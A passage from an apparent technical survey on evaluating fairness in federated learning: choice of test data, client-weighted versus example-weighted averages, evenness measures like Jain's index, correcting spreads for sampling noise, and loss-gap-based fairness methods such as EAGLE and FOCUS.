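After splitting the data and training the models, an evaluator scores each client and condenses the scores into a few numbers. How each step is done can change which method looks fairer. By some standard summaries, a model can look fairer even though it is less accurate for every client.

### Which data to test on

Most researchers test the model on data that each client kept out of training. Yue and colleagues, for example, randomly assign 70% of each client's data to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing. A client's score then estimates how well the model will do on more data of the same kind, such as letters in the client's own handwriting and usual mix. However, the test sets are small. In Li and colleagues' test on Sentiment140, a dataset of tweets, an account has 53 tweets on average and a tenth of them are for testing, so one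 wrong answer changes a typical account's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points.

Naseer and Shoaib instead use one common test set and score each client on the part that covers its topics. With 1,900 test articles per topic, chance has little effect on the scores. But the scores don't reflect how often each topic occurs in the client's own data. Suppose 95% of a client's articles are about sport and 5% about business, and the model is right on 98% of sport articles and 70% of business articles. Its accuracy is 96.6% on the client's own data but 84% on the common test set, which contains as many business articles as sport articles.

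In a label split, the evaluator can correct this by weighting the model's accuracy on each class by the client's share of that class. This again gives 96.6%, with much less noise than a small held-out set would. The correction does not work for a natural split, where one writer's sevens may be harder to read than another's.

A third option is to test on clients that never took part in training, such as phones bought after the model is finished. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* defines the "participation gap" as the difference between performance on these clients and performance on held-out data from clients that did train. The spread can differ too, since a model may perform evenly across the clients it trained on but unevenly across new ones.

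The evaluator has to set these clients aside before training starts. This is easy with 3,550 writers, but with eight hospitals, setting aside even one removes an eighth of the clients from training. A personalised method also needs a rule for new clients, since they have no personal model yet. They can either use the shared model as it is or first adapt it to a little of their own data, and the evaluator should report which they did.

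### Training loss is a poor measure of fairness

Some researchers measure fairness on the training data. *FairGFL* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations, when the clients' parts of the network overlap. It measures accuracy on a common held-out test set, but it measures fairness by the variance and entropy of the shared model's loss on each client's training data.

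A low training loss may only mean that the model has memorised a client's examples. In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues raised the average overlap between clients from 0 to 20% on two citation networks. FedAvg's training loss fell but its test loss rose, so training loss was a poor guide to how well the model would classify new papers. Their own method, FairGFL, had the smallest variance in losses on these networks, but this does not establish that its performance is more even on unseen papers. Holding out some of each client's papers would have tested that.

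The method with the lower variance of accuracy can also differ between training and test data. Li and colleagues compared q-FFL with equal sampling of clients on 31 Shakespeare roles. On the training text, the variance was clearly lower under equal sampling (32) than under q-FFL (56). On the test text, it was 71 under equal sampling and 54 under q-FFL, but results varied too much between runs for either method to be clearly better. Li and colleagues suspect that equal sampling overfits the roles with little text. On their other three datasets, q-FFL had the lower variance on both training and test data.

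### Counting clients or counting examples

An average over clients can count every client equally or every test example equally. If client k has n_k test examples and accuracy a_k, the two averages are

- by client: (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_K) / K
- by example: (n_1 a_1 + n_2 a_2 + … + n_K a_K) / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_K)

Suppose one client has 800 test examples and two others have 100 each. Model X is right on 90%, 60% and 60% of them, and model Y on 84%, 72% and 72%. Averaged over examples, X is better, with 84.0% against 81.6%. Averaged over clients, Y is better, with 76% against 70%. Caldas and colleagues point out that averaging over examples favors heavy users. That may be right for a company that wants the most correct predictions, but a fairness test is about clients, so it should always include the average over clients.

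The two averages have also moved in opposite directions in published results. In Li and colleagues' Shakespeare experiment, q-FFL raised the average by example by one point but lowered the average by role from 61.4% to 60.0%. That drop is about equal to its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

Li and colleagues' figures may also help explain why FedAvg averaged 53.2% on 31 roles in one of Yue and colleagues' Shakespeare tests but 63.6% on the 35 roles of the gender test. Yue and colleagues' formula counts roles equally. But their 53.2%, which varied by only 0.3 points between runs, looks much more like Li and colleagues' average by example (51.1%, varying by 0.3) than their average by role (61.4%, varying by 2.7). If Yue and colleagues counted examples in the first test and roles in the second, that would account for most of the difference. Weighting is therefore a likelier explanation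 than a comparison with the 51.1% alone suggests. It still would not explain why the men's roles, which have more text, score so high, since in Li and colleagues' data the long roles must score lower than the short ones.

*Clust-PSI-PFL* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Elbamby and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping clients with similar label mixes and training one model per group. It computes global accuracy over examples and "client fairness" over clients. The first fairness measure is each client's distance from perfect accuracy, averaged over clients. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, this equals 100% minus the average client accuracy. A method that makes every client 5 points more accurate therefore improves this measure by 5 points without changing the differences between clients. The second measure is the standard deviation of the same distances, which equals the standard deviation of client accuracy.

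### Formulas for evenness

The table applies the common measures to two models with four clients each. In the formulas, ā is the unweighted average of the clients' accuracies, Σ sums over all K clients, and s_k is client k's accuracy divided by the sum of all accuracies.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' accuracies (%) | a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4 | 90, 88, 86, 60 | 62, 62, 61, 59 |
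| Mean | ā = Σ a_k / K | 81 | 61 |
| Variance | Σ (a_k − ā)² / K | 149 | 1.5 |
| Spread | square root of the variance | 12.2 | 1.2 |
| Discrepancy | highest accuracy − lowest accuracy | 30 | 3 |
| Cosine similarity to the all-ones vector | ā / √(Σ a_k² / K) | 0.989 | 0.9998 |
| Jain's index | (Σ a_k)² / (K Σ a_k²) | 0.978 | 0.9996 |
| Entropy | −Σ s_k ln s_k | 1.374 | 1.386 |

Lower values of the variance, spread and discrepancy mean more evenness, as do higher values of the last three measures. Model B is fairer by all six measures, although all four clients are better off with model A. Switching from A to B would lower one client's accuracy from 60% to 59% and the other three clients' accuracy by 25 to 28 points.

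The spread is easier to read than the variance, which is in squared percentage points. Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K, which would raise A's spread to 14.1, but with 100 clients the difference is negligible. The error on the spread is roughly the error on the variance divided by twice the spread, so Li and colleagues' variance of 82 ± 41 for FedAvg on Shakespeare becomes a spread of 9.1 ± 2.3. Taking the square root of both numbers would wrongly give 9.1 ± 6.4. Yue and colleagues may have done this, since they report 9.25 ± 6.17 for the same kind of test. If so, their baseline spread is more certain than it looks, and so is GIFAIR-FL's reduction of it.

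The ± in most results tables does not measure differences between clients. *Learning to Collaborate Over Graphs* (Elbakary, Ben Issaid and Bennis, 2025), for example, uses the average accuracy across clients as its main score and gives the standard deviation of that average over five runs. A score of 80 ± 0.5 reported this way means that the average hardly changes when the experiment is repeated. Half the clients could still have 100% accuracy and the other half 60%.

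### Jain's index, cosine similarity and entropy

Jain's index comes from computer networking, where it measures how evenly users share capacity. It equals 1 when all clients have the same accuracy and 1/K when only one client has nonzero accuracy. Cosine similarity treats the K accuracies as a vector and compares its direction with that of (1, 1, …, 1), which represents perfect equality. Li and colleagues report the angle between the two vectors, which is 8.6 degrees for model A and 1.2 for model B.

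Jain's index is the square of the cosine similarity, so a paper that reports both has reported one measure twice. Both depend only on the spread divided by the mean:

Jain's index = 1 / (1 + (spread / ā)²)

Entropy reaches its maximum, ln K, when all accuracies are equal. Li and colleagues report the gap between the entropy and that maximum. The gap is 0.0121 for A and 0.0002 for B. When accuracies differ only slightly, the gap is roughly half of (spread / ā)², so entropy usually ranks models in the same order as Jain's index.

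One advantage of dividing by the mean is that a fall in average accuracy counts against the model. On Li and colleagues' synthetic data, raising q from 2 to 5 lowered both the variance and the average accuracy, and the angle rose from 15.6 to 16.3 degrees. The model with q = 5 is therefore fairer by variance but less fair by angle. The choice of measure also affects the comparison with equal sampling on these data. Equal sampling has the higher variance, but the angles are practically tied (15.6 degrees for equal sampling against 16.0).

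The protection is weak, though, as model B shows. If a model's accuracy halves for every client, the spread also halves and Jain's index stays the same.

Jain's index is also hard to interpret because it is nearly always close to 1. Two clients with accuracies of 99% and 95% have an index of 0.9996, the same as model B's, even though the second client's error rate is five times the first's. The index is 0.69 if the evaluator computes it on error rates instead.

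These measures are even more misleading for losses, where a smaller number is better. Suppose a new model reduces two clients' losses from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.01 and 0.05. Both clients gain a lot, but the entropy falls from 0.56 to 0.45 and Jain's index from 0.80 to 0.69, so the new model looks less fair. The entropy figures in *FairGFL* have this weakness, and they also come from training data.

A theorem about q-FFL has a related weakness. Li and colleagues prove that, in a version that weights clients equally, the cosine similarity of the losses is at least as high at q = 1 as at q = 0. The proof relies on the average loss being at least as high at q = 1, so a higher average loss counts towards the improvement. In their experiments, they apply the measure to test accuracy, which avoids this problem.

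Researchers have also used Jain's index to measure how evenly the server selects clients for training, replacing each client's accuracy in the formula with the number of rounds it took part in. If the server picks four clients 25 times each, the index is 1, even if their accuracies are those of model A. Evaluators should therefore check which numbers went into a high Jain's index.

### The worst-served clients

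The worst tenth is the average accuracy of the 10% of clients with the lowest accuracies, and the best tenth is the average for the 10% with the highest. Unlike the measures of evenness, the worst tenth cannot improve just because well-served clients lose accuracy. With four clients, the nearest equivalent is the lowest accuracy, which is 60% for model A and 59% for model B, so A ranks first by this measure.

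Caldas and colleagues recommend reporting the 10th, 50th (median) and 90th percentiles of accuracy across clients. A tenth of the clients fall below the 10th percentile. They tested models on Sentiment140 with different minimum numbers of tweets per user. When they included users with only three tweets, the median accuracy fell slightly but the 25th percentile fell sharply, so reporting only the median would have missed most of the harm.

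The 10th percentile marks the edge of the worst-served group and is insensitive to changes in accuracy within it. If ten clients out of a hundred have 5% accuracy and the next one has 60%, raising all ten to 55% barely moves the 10th percentile, but it raises the average accuracy of the worst tenth by 50 points. With few clients, a percentile can also be far from any client's accuracy, as it is for model A, where a common interpolation method gives a 10th percentile of 67.8%. The average of the worst tenth is therefore the better choice if there is room for only one number.

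### Models that help every group but score as less fair

Models A and B are invented, but the same reversal occurs in Yue and colleagues' results. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of GIFAIR-FL's shared model and its personalised version in the handwriting test with three groups and in the Shakespeare test with men's and women's roles.

| Test | Group | Shared model | Personalised model | Gain (points) |
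|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | Capitals | 83.41 | 83.96 | 0.55 |
| Handwriting | Lowercase | 88.29 | 91.05 | 2.76 |
| Handwriting | Mixed | 84.37 | 84.98 | 0.61 |
| Handwriting | Discrepancy | 4.88 | 7.09 | |
| Shakespeare | Men | 67.42 | 73.95 | 6.53 |
| Shakespeare | Women | 52.04 | 54.88 | 2.84 |
| Shakespeare | Discrepancy | 15.38 | 19.07 | |

The personalised model is more accurate for all five groups, but the discrepancy is larger in both tests. Personalisation therefore reduces fairness by Yue and colleagues' own definition, which compares the variance between groups, although they write that it improves accuracy "without sacrificing fairness". In the Shakespeare test, the discrepancy grew because the men gained 6.5 points and the women 2.8.

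Choosing the model with the smaller discrepancy would give both men and women a worse model. The Shakespeare gains are at least four times their standard errors, so they are not due to chance. In the handwriting test, only the lowercase group clearly gains, and the other two groups do about equally well with either model.

One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as accurate for every client and more accurate for at least one. Model A Pareto-dominates model B. The personalised Shakespeare model dominates the shared one on group averages, but it may not do so role by role, because some women's roles could have lost accuracy while the women's average rose.

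### A minimum report

A report of a fairness test should include at least the following for every method:

- The mean accuracy by client, and the mean by example if it differs noticeably.
- The accuracy of the worst tenth of clients, or of the worst client if there are fewer than about 20.
- The spread, with a correction for the part that comes from small test sets.
- The full distribution of client accuracies, as a plot or a downloadable list.
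- A check for Pareto dominance between the methods.

Li and colleagues' results on vehicle-sensor data show how the first three work together. The data come from 23 sensors, so the worst and best tenths each cover only two or three. The last column shows results for their personalised variant of q-FFL.

| Measure | FedAvg (q = 0) | q-FFL (q = 5) | Each sensor picks its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy by example (%) | 87.3 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
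| Worst tenth (%) | 43.0 | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| Best tenth (%) | 95.7 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Spread (points) | 17.1 | 6.9 | 7.2 |

The spread falls by 10 points from FedAvg to q-FFL, mostly because the worst tenth of sensors gains 27 points while the best tenth loses less than 2. Letting each sensor pick its own model then improves the mean and the best tenth and leaves the worst tenth about the same. The spread rises slightly, but that is no reason here to prefer the single q-FFL model.

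To check for dominance, the evaluator scores both models on the same test data for each client and subtracts one accuracy from the other. With hundreds of clients, at least one will nearly always lose a little, if only by chance, so strict dominance is rare. A more useful summary gives the number of clients that gained, the number that lost by more than a margin set in advance, and the size of the biggest loss. If a client has 45 test images, a single image changes its accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, so the margin has to be larger than that.

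This check is still needed when the full distribution is plotted. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues plot, for each accuracy level, the share of clients at or below it. If one method's curve lies to the right of another's everywhere, its worst client does better than the other method's worst client, and the same holds at every rank. But the clients at a given rank may differ between the two methods. Suppose one model gives two clients accuracies of 60% and 80%, and another gives them 85% and 65%. The second model's curve lies further to the right, since its worst client has 65% rather than 60% and its best has 85% rather than 80%, yet the second client has lost 15 points.

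The most useful thing a paper can publish is a file of scores with one row per client and one column per method, because the mean and spread don't show which clients gained or lost. On the 31 Shakespeare roles, for example, GIFAIR-FL's personalised model has both a higher mean and a larger spread than its shared model. This could happen whether every role gained from personalisation or several lost.

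## Separating real differences between clients from sampling noise

A model's accuracy on a client's test set is only an estimate of its true accuracy for that client. If a model reads 36 of a writer's 45 test images correctly, its measured accuracy is 80%, but its true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of that writer's characters, could easily be 74% or 86%. These errors make clients' scores differ even when the model serves every client equally well, so measuring unfairness by the spread of scores counts sampling noise as unfairness.

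### The noise floor

Suppose the model is right on each of a client's test items with probability p, independently of the others. One item scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its score has variance p(1 − p). The client's accuracy is the average of n such scores, and averaging divides the variance by n:

variance of measured accuracy = p(1 − p) / n

If every client has a true accuracy of p = 0.8 and n = 45 test examples, the variance of measured accuracy is p(1 − p)/n = 0.16/45 = 0.0036, a standard deviation of 6.0 points. This is the noise floor, the spread that would appear across hundreds of equally accurate clients. The lowest tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst tenth of these clients would score about 69.5% on average and the best tenth about 90.5%.

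| Test items per client | Floor at 80% accuracy (points) | Floor at 95% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| 45 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Halving the standard deviation that sampling noise causes in a client's measured accuracy requires four times as many test items. At 80% accuracy, reducing it to 2 percentage points requires 400 test items per client, but a FEMNIST writer has only 227 images on average for training and testing together.

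The part of the spread between clients that comes from chance also shrinks as accuracy rises. A method that raises every client from 80% to 95% accuracy roughly halves it, and will look more even across clients for that reason alone.

The formula assumes independent items, which neighbouring characters in a Shakespeare speech are not, because a model that misjudges the subject of a speech tends to miss several characters in a row. For such text, the true floor is higher than the formula gives.

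### Subtracting the noise

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, worked out what this does to measures of unfairness. They write about demographic groups, but the argument holds for clients too. Each measured accuracy is the true accuracy plus an independent error that averages zero. The variances add, so on average

observed variance = true variance + mean squared standard error

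where a client's squared standard error is the p(1 − p)/n above. The second term is never negative, so the observed variance overstates the real differences.

Sampling noise also inflates the other common measures. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups and computed six measures, including the highest accuracy minus the lowest and the generalised entropy index. All six came out too high, and the error grew as the number of groups rose and each group shrank. A model can therefore look less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands when the real differences are the same size. In federated learning, dividing the same data among 500 clients instead of 50 has the same effect.

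Their correction, which goes back to William Cochran in 1954, subtracts the mean squared standard error from the observed variance and sets negative results to zero. An evaluator can estimate a client's squared standard error as a(1 − a)/n, where a is the client's measured accuracy and n is the number of examples in its test set. Dividing by n − 1 instead is better for tiny test sets, because the estimate is then right on average for any n above 1.

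Intervals for the corrected variance usually come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws each client's test items at random, with replacement, and recomputes the result. Redrawing adds a second layer of noise, so subtracting one layer is not enough. In a simulation of 100 groups that all had 80% accuracy, the 95% bootstrap intervals missed the true variance of zero in all 1,000 repeats, whether or not one layer was subtracted. When Lum and colleagues subtracted both layers, roughly 2a(1 − a)/n for a group with accuracy a and n test items, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time.

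The correction can change a conclusion. On a census dataset used to predict who earns over $50,000, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and age in the share of high earners the model identified, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, about 15 people.

### Recomputing published spreads

Most federated learning papers don't publish each client's score, but the mean accuracy and the size of the test sets are enough for a rough correction for sampling noise. The table applies this correction to Yue and colleagues' results on 500 FEMNIST writers and on 100 clients with five letters each, using each method's mean accuracy for p. It assumes that every writer has 45 test images, a fifth of the average number of images per writer reported by Caldas and colleagues. The label-skewed clients have exactly 100 test images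 each.

| Test | Method | Reported spread | Noise floor | Corrected spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 writers | FedAvg | 11.1 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| 500 writers | AFL | 9.9 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 500 writers | Ditto | 10.1 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 500 writers | GIFAIR-FL | 5.2 | 5.6 | none left |
| 500 writers | GIFAIR-FL-Per | 4.5 | 5.5 | none left |
| Five letters each | FedAvg | 22.3 | 4.1 | 21.9 |
| Five letters each | TERM | 13.8 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
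| Five letters each | GIFAIR-FL | 5.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

In the label-skewed test the correction slightly helps GIFAIR-FL. Its spread was 26% of FedAvg's before the correction and is 21% after it.

On the 500 writers, the two versions of GIFAIR-FL have spreads of 5.2 and 4.5 points, both below the floor, which no training method should be able to achieve. Even if a method made the true accuracies identical, the test images would still scatter the scores by about 5.5 points, and any real differences between writers would add to that. With 500 clients, the scatter varies by only about 0.2 points from one draw of test images to the next, so chance might explain the 5.2 but not the 4.5.

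The assumption of 45 test images per writer can't explain it either. A floor of 4.5 points would require about 66 test images per writer, or 330 images per writer in total, and a random sample of 500 writers will not average 100 images more than the population. Writers also have unequal amounts of data, which raises the floor by about 7% because small test sets add more noise than large ones remove.

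Yue and colleagues do not explain this. They may have averaged each writer's accuracy over the five repeats before computing the spread, which would cancel some of the noise, or scored the models on more than the held-out fifth. The FedAvg row looks sound, since the experiments in *Ditto* on 205 writers also gave a mean of 80.4% and a spread of 11 points. None of the ten approaches compared in that paper had a spread below 9. Until someone publishes the writers' individual scores, I would not treat 5.2 and 4.5 as measurements of fairness.

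The same calculation changes how much q-FFL appears to achieve in Li and colleagues' experiments, which used a tenth of each client's data for testing. The table gives the reported variance, followed in brackets by the variance expected from noise, both in squared percentage points.

| Dataset | Test items per client | FedAvg | q-FFL | Reported cut | Corrected cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 190 | 291 (6) | 48 (6) | 84% | 85% |
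| Synthetic | 13 | 724 (138) | 472 (142) | 35% | 44% |
| Tweets | 5 | 697 (431) | 509 (422) | 27% | 67% |

The vehicle result hardly depends on the correction. On the tweets, more than half of FedAvg's variance is probably noise. The accuracies on training data, which has eight times as many tweets per account, support this. Their variances were 278 and 143, which are 419 and 366 lower than the test variances. The extra noise from the smaller test sets should add about 380 and 370 to the variances.

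The corrected cut of 67% is still unreliable because the accounts differ a lot in size. Allowing for that raises the expected noise to roughly 580, more than the whole variance under q-FFL. The data are compatible with q-FFL serving all the accounts equally well, and also with an improvement smaller than 67%.

### The worst client and the smallest clients

Picking the client with the lowest score tends to select for both poor model performance on its data and bad luck in its test items. If every client has a true accuracy of 80% and is tested on 45 images, the lowest score will be around 69% among 20 clients, 65% among 100 and 62% among 500. Worst-client scores from tests with different numbers of clients are therefore not comparable.

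An evaluator can keep sampling noise from biasing the score of the worst tenth of clients by splitting each client's test items in two. The evaluator uses the first half to pick the worst tenth and the second half to score them. If the model's true accuracy were 80% for every client, the second score would average 80%. If the model is really less accurate for some clients, they will still score low. However, picking the worst clients is less reliable with only half the test items.

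Much of the gap between the average account and the worst tenth in Li and colleagues' tweet data would appear even if the model were equally accurate on every account. Suppose its accuracy were 65% on each and every account had exactly five test tweets. The model would get all five right on about 12% of the accounts, so the best tenth would score 100%, while the worst tenth would score about 28%. Li and colleagues report 100.0% for the best tenth under both FedAvg and q-FFL, with no variation between runs, and 15.9% (FedAvg) and 23.0% (q-FFL) for the worst tenth.

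These accounts are a selection of 1,101 relatively active ones. The full Sentiment140 dataset in the collection by Caldas and colleagues has 660,120 accounts with an average of 2.4 tweets each, so a typical account has at most one tweet for testing and scores either 0% or 100%. If the model were right on 75% of everyone's tweets, a quarter of such accounts would score 0%, the standard deviation would be 43 points, and the worst tenth would score 0%. If a better training method raised accuracy to 85% for everybody, the worst tenth would still score 0%.

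Caldas and colleagues found that the 25th percentile fell sharply when they included accounts with as few as three tweets. Sampling noise would have caused some of that fall even if the model served small accounts as well as large ones.

Pooling clients of similar size is better than dropping the smallest ones, which Lum and colleagues warn removes already marginalised groups from the analysis. An evaluation can report one accuracy for all accounts with one to five tweets, another for those with six to twenty, and so on. This shows whether the model performs poorly on small clients as a group, though it can't identify which individual accounts are affected.

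When two groups are compared and few examples have group labels, the difference between the groups needs its own confidence interval. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) derives one from Bernstein bounds, which limit how far an average can stray from its true value, and covers common criteria such as equal success rates and equal true positive rates. By a rough calculation, with 45 test items in each group and 80% accuracy, the 95% interval extends about 17 percentage points either side of the measured difference in accuracy. Narrowing it to 5 points either side takes about 490 items per group.

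### What a ± over five runs covers

Results tables usually give a mean and a ± over five runs. The ± reflects only the variation caused by what the researchers changed between runs, and there are at least four things they could have changed.

| Source of variation | What a new run would change |
|---|---|
| Test items | Which of each client's examples are held out |
| Clients | Which writers or accounts take part at all |
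| Partition | How an artificial split deals the data to clients |
| Training | Starting values, the order of the data, the clients picked each round |

Li and colleagues repeated their main tests on five random divisions of each client's data, so their ± values include variation from which items landed in the test set, but not from the choice of clients, which stayed the same. For the Fashion-MNIST comparison with AFL, they changed only the starting values. Yue and colleagues write that they repeated each experiment five times, but that description doesn't specify what changed between runs.

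Testing only some clients adds uncertainty if the claim is about more than those clients. Yue and colleagues report FedAvg's mean accuracy on 31 Shakespeare roles as 53.21% ± 0.31. The ± measures how closely that mean would repeat on the same 31 roles. Accuracy has a standard deviation of 9.25 points across those roles, so as an estimate for all 1,129 roles, the mean has a standard error of 9.25/√31, or about 1.7 points.

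Averaging over runs does not remove the noise floor, because every run has one. Five runs on 500 equal clients would each give a spread of about 5.5 points, with a ± of 0.2 across runs. The small ± would make the 5.5 look like a precise measurement of unfairness.

In other cases the ± is larger than the differences between most methods. In one set of results from Kharaghani and colleagues, where accuracy is about 94%, FedAvg's variance on the most uneven split is 0.07 ± 0.07 and FairGrad*'s is 0.05 ± 0.05. A variance can't be negative, so a ± as large as the mean suggests that a few runs had much higher variances than the rest. Only AFL, at 0.30 ± 0.07, stands apart from the other methods.

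A single run gives no estimate of variation between runs. Naseer and Shoaib, whose DistilBERT results rest on one random split, repeated their test with lower learning rates and found that the gap at α = 0.1 persisted. This rules out the higher learning rate as the explanation, but it does not show how large the gap would be on another split.

### A comparison that allows for chance

*Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues, 2026) handles most of these problems well. It tests UPGrad, which, like FedMGDA+, looks for a step that raises no client's loss. The researchers changed only the direction of FedAvg's update and kept its length, so that UPGrad could not win by effectively using a higher learning rate.

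Their smallest test sets came from a dataset of cat and dog photographs. Each client had 21 to 59 validation images, so one prediction moved a client's accuracy by 1.7 to 4.8 points. Gwardys and colleagues point out that differences in worst-client accuracy on this dataset amount to a few predictions.

The experiments used 15 seeds on CIFAR-10 and 10 on the pet photographs. For each seed, both methods started from the same partition and the same initial model, and the analysis used the difference between their results. Pairing removes the effect of anything the methods share, such as an unusually hard partition. It also largely cancels the noise floor, which is nearly the same for two models of similar accuracy. Pairing also reduces noise within a client. If two models agree on 39 of 45 images, and one is correct on four of the remaining six and the other on two, the standard error of the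 difference is 5.4 points. Testing them on separate sets of 45 images would give about 8.4.

Gwardys and colleagues computed seven metrics in three set-ups, for a total of 21 tests. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one of the 21 would be significant by chance even if UPGrad had no effect. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by 21 to get 0.0024. The correction is strict here because several of the metrics measure nearly the same thing.

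UPGrad had the better average in all twelve fairness comparisons, covering the worst client, the worst tenth of clients, the gap between best and worst, and the spread. None of the twelve differences passed the corrected significance threshold, though many papers would have reported one of them as a fairness improvement: on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet split, the worst client gained 1.6 points and did better in 12 of the 15 seeds (p = 0.047). The four results that did pass were all for average accuracy.

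A result that fails such a test does not show that two methods are equal, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. To test for equality, Gwardys and colleagues used an equivalence test. They set 0.5 points of accuracy as the smallest difference that matters, then checked whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lay between −0.5 and +0.5. Their results include all the possible outcomes.

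| Comparison of UPGrad with FedAvg | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet split, test accuracy | +0.78 | +0.55 to +1.01 | A gain larger than the margin |
| Pet photographs, test accuracy | +0.52 | +0.33 to +0.71 | A gain, possibly too small to matter |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client, test accuracy | −0.23 | −0.66 to +0.20 | Undecided |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client, average over clients | 0.00 | −0.38 to +0.38 | Equivalent |

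Even the clear gains depended on a fault in the training code, which skipped the same fifth of the pet photographs in every round. When Gwardys and colleagues put those images back, UPGrad's lead fell to 0.07 points, which is equivalent to zero, and for the worst client it went from 1.2 points ahead to 0.3 points behind. Running more seeds with the original code would not have revealed the problem, because the fault affected every seed.

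The study has limitations, most of which the researchers disclose. The same seed sets both the partition and the starting values, so the results can't separate their effects. The researchers added seeds after seeing preliminary runs, although the added seeds gave the same result when analysed alone. They also give no equivalence margin for the spread, so an evaluator would have to choose one to claim that two methods are equally fair.

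Equivalence testing can check the usual claim that fair training methods even out accuracy with little or no loss in the average. On the tweets, Li and colleagues report average accuracies of 65.1% ± 4.8 for FedAvg and 66.5% ± 0.2 for q-FFL. With five runs, FedAvg's average is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the experiment can't establish that q-FFL stays within their 1% limit. On the vehicle data, the averages are 87.3% ± 0.5 and 87.7% ± 0.7, and the claim holds because the 90% interval for q-FFL's average minus FedAvg's runs from about −0.3 to +1.1 points.

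Five runs are too few for the sign test, the simplest paired test, which counts only how many seeds favour each method. If all five seeds favour the same method, p is 2/32, or about 0.06. Passing the threshold of 0.0024 takes at least ten seeds that all favour the same method.

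## Telling a neglected client from a client with hard data

Even after allowing for small test sets, an evaluator will usually find that a shared model is less accurate for some clients than for others. Training may have favoured other clients, or a client's data may be so hard to predict, as with a hospital's blurred scans, that no model would do well on them. Both causes contribute to the spread of accuracy across clients, so a method that drives the spread to zero may have to make the model less accurate for clients with easy data.

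### The cost of equal loss

*Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026) gives a short proof of how large this harm can be. As before, F_k(θ) is client k's loss under the model θ. Let F_k* be the client's attainable loss, the lowest loss any model of the same type can reach on that client's data.

1. No model can beat the minimum, so F_k(θ) ≥ F_k* for every client k.
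2. Suppose a shared model gives every client the same loss c. Then c ≥ F_k* for every k.
3. So c is at least as high as the largest of the attainable losses.

If two clients have lowest attainable losses of 0.1 and 0.6, a model that gives them equal losses must give both at least 0.6. The first client's loss is then at least six times as high as it needs to be.

The same argument works for accuracy: if all clients have equal accuracy, it cannot exceed the best accuracy attainable for the client with the hardest task. Erraji and colleagues built an example with three clients, each separating two clouds of points. The clouds are far apart for one client, overlap for another and nearly coincide for the third. If the two classes are equally common, the best possible accuracies are about 99.8%, 76% and 56%, so a model with equal accuracy for all three could not exceed about 56%, barely better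 than chance. When Erraji and colleagues trained models on these data with AFL and q-FFL, both methods raised the loss of the client with the easiest task towards that of the client with the hardest.

The argument is strongest against requiring exactly equal accuracy across clients. Li and colleagues do not require this, and their rule for choosing q limits the harm by keeping mean accuracy close to FedAvg's.

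### Loss gap parity and EAGLE

Erraji and colleagues propose comparing clients by their loss gaps, r_k = F_k(θ) − F_k*, where F_k(θ) is the model's loss on client k and F_k* is the lowest loss attainable on that client's data. A model satisfies loss gap parity, up to a tolerance ε, if the variance of the gaps across clients is at most ε. In the three-phone example, each owner's answer time never varies, so the lowest attainable loss on each phone is zero and the gaps equal the losses. Phone C's loss of 79.2 under FedAvg is therefore due entirely to neglect.

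The client with the highest loss may not be the one with the largest gap between its loss and the lowest loss it could attain. In the example by Mohri and colleagues, one client's label is always 1 and the other's is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so their lowest attainable losses are 0 and 0.69. The table gives three shared models for this pair.

| What the model achieves | Probability it gives to 1 | Losses (predictable, random) | Gaps (predictable, random) |
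|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.75 | 0.29, 0.84 | 0.29, 0.14 |
| Equal losses | 0.50 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.00 |
| Equal gaps | 0.80 | 0.22, 0.92 | 0.22, 0.22 |

The client with random labels has the higher loss but the smaller gap under the model with the lowest average loss. Equalising losses shifts the model towards this client, while equalising gaps shifts it away.

EAGLE, the training method in the same paper, minimises the plain average of the client losses plus λ times a penalty proportional to the variance of the gaps. This again amounts to changing the clients' weights. With K clients and an average gap of r̄, client k's weight is

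w_k = 1 + (4λK/(K − 1)) × (r_k − r̄)

Each client measures its gap on the model it receives, and the server uses the gaps to set the weights for the next round.

These weights can be negative. If the current model gives a loss of 0.6 to both of the two clients with attainable losses of 0.1 and 0.6, their gaps are 0.5 and 0, so at λ = 1 their weights are 3 and −1. The second client then trains to raise its own loss. With ten clients and λ = 1, EAGLE gives a negative weight to any client whose gap is more than 0.225 below the average. EAGLE rescales the weights to keep training stable, but it preserves their signs. GIFAIR-FL avoids negative weights by capping λ at λ_max.

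### FOCUS and the desert criterion

In *FOCUS*, Chu, Xie and colleagues (2022) had earlier measured unfairness as the largest difference in loss gap between any two clients. They argue that requiring equal accuracy worsens results for hospitals with detailed, carefully labelled data, which may then have no reason to take part.

The training method, also called FOCUS, keeps several models on the server. Each client measures its loss under each model and gives more weight to those that fit its data well. The client then trains a copy of each model, and the server averages the copies according to the clients' weights. To make predictions, a client combines the models using its own weights. Clients with different data therefore get different predictors, so FOCUS belongs in the table of personalised methods.

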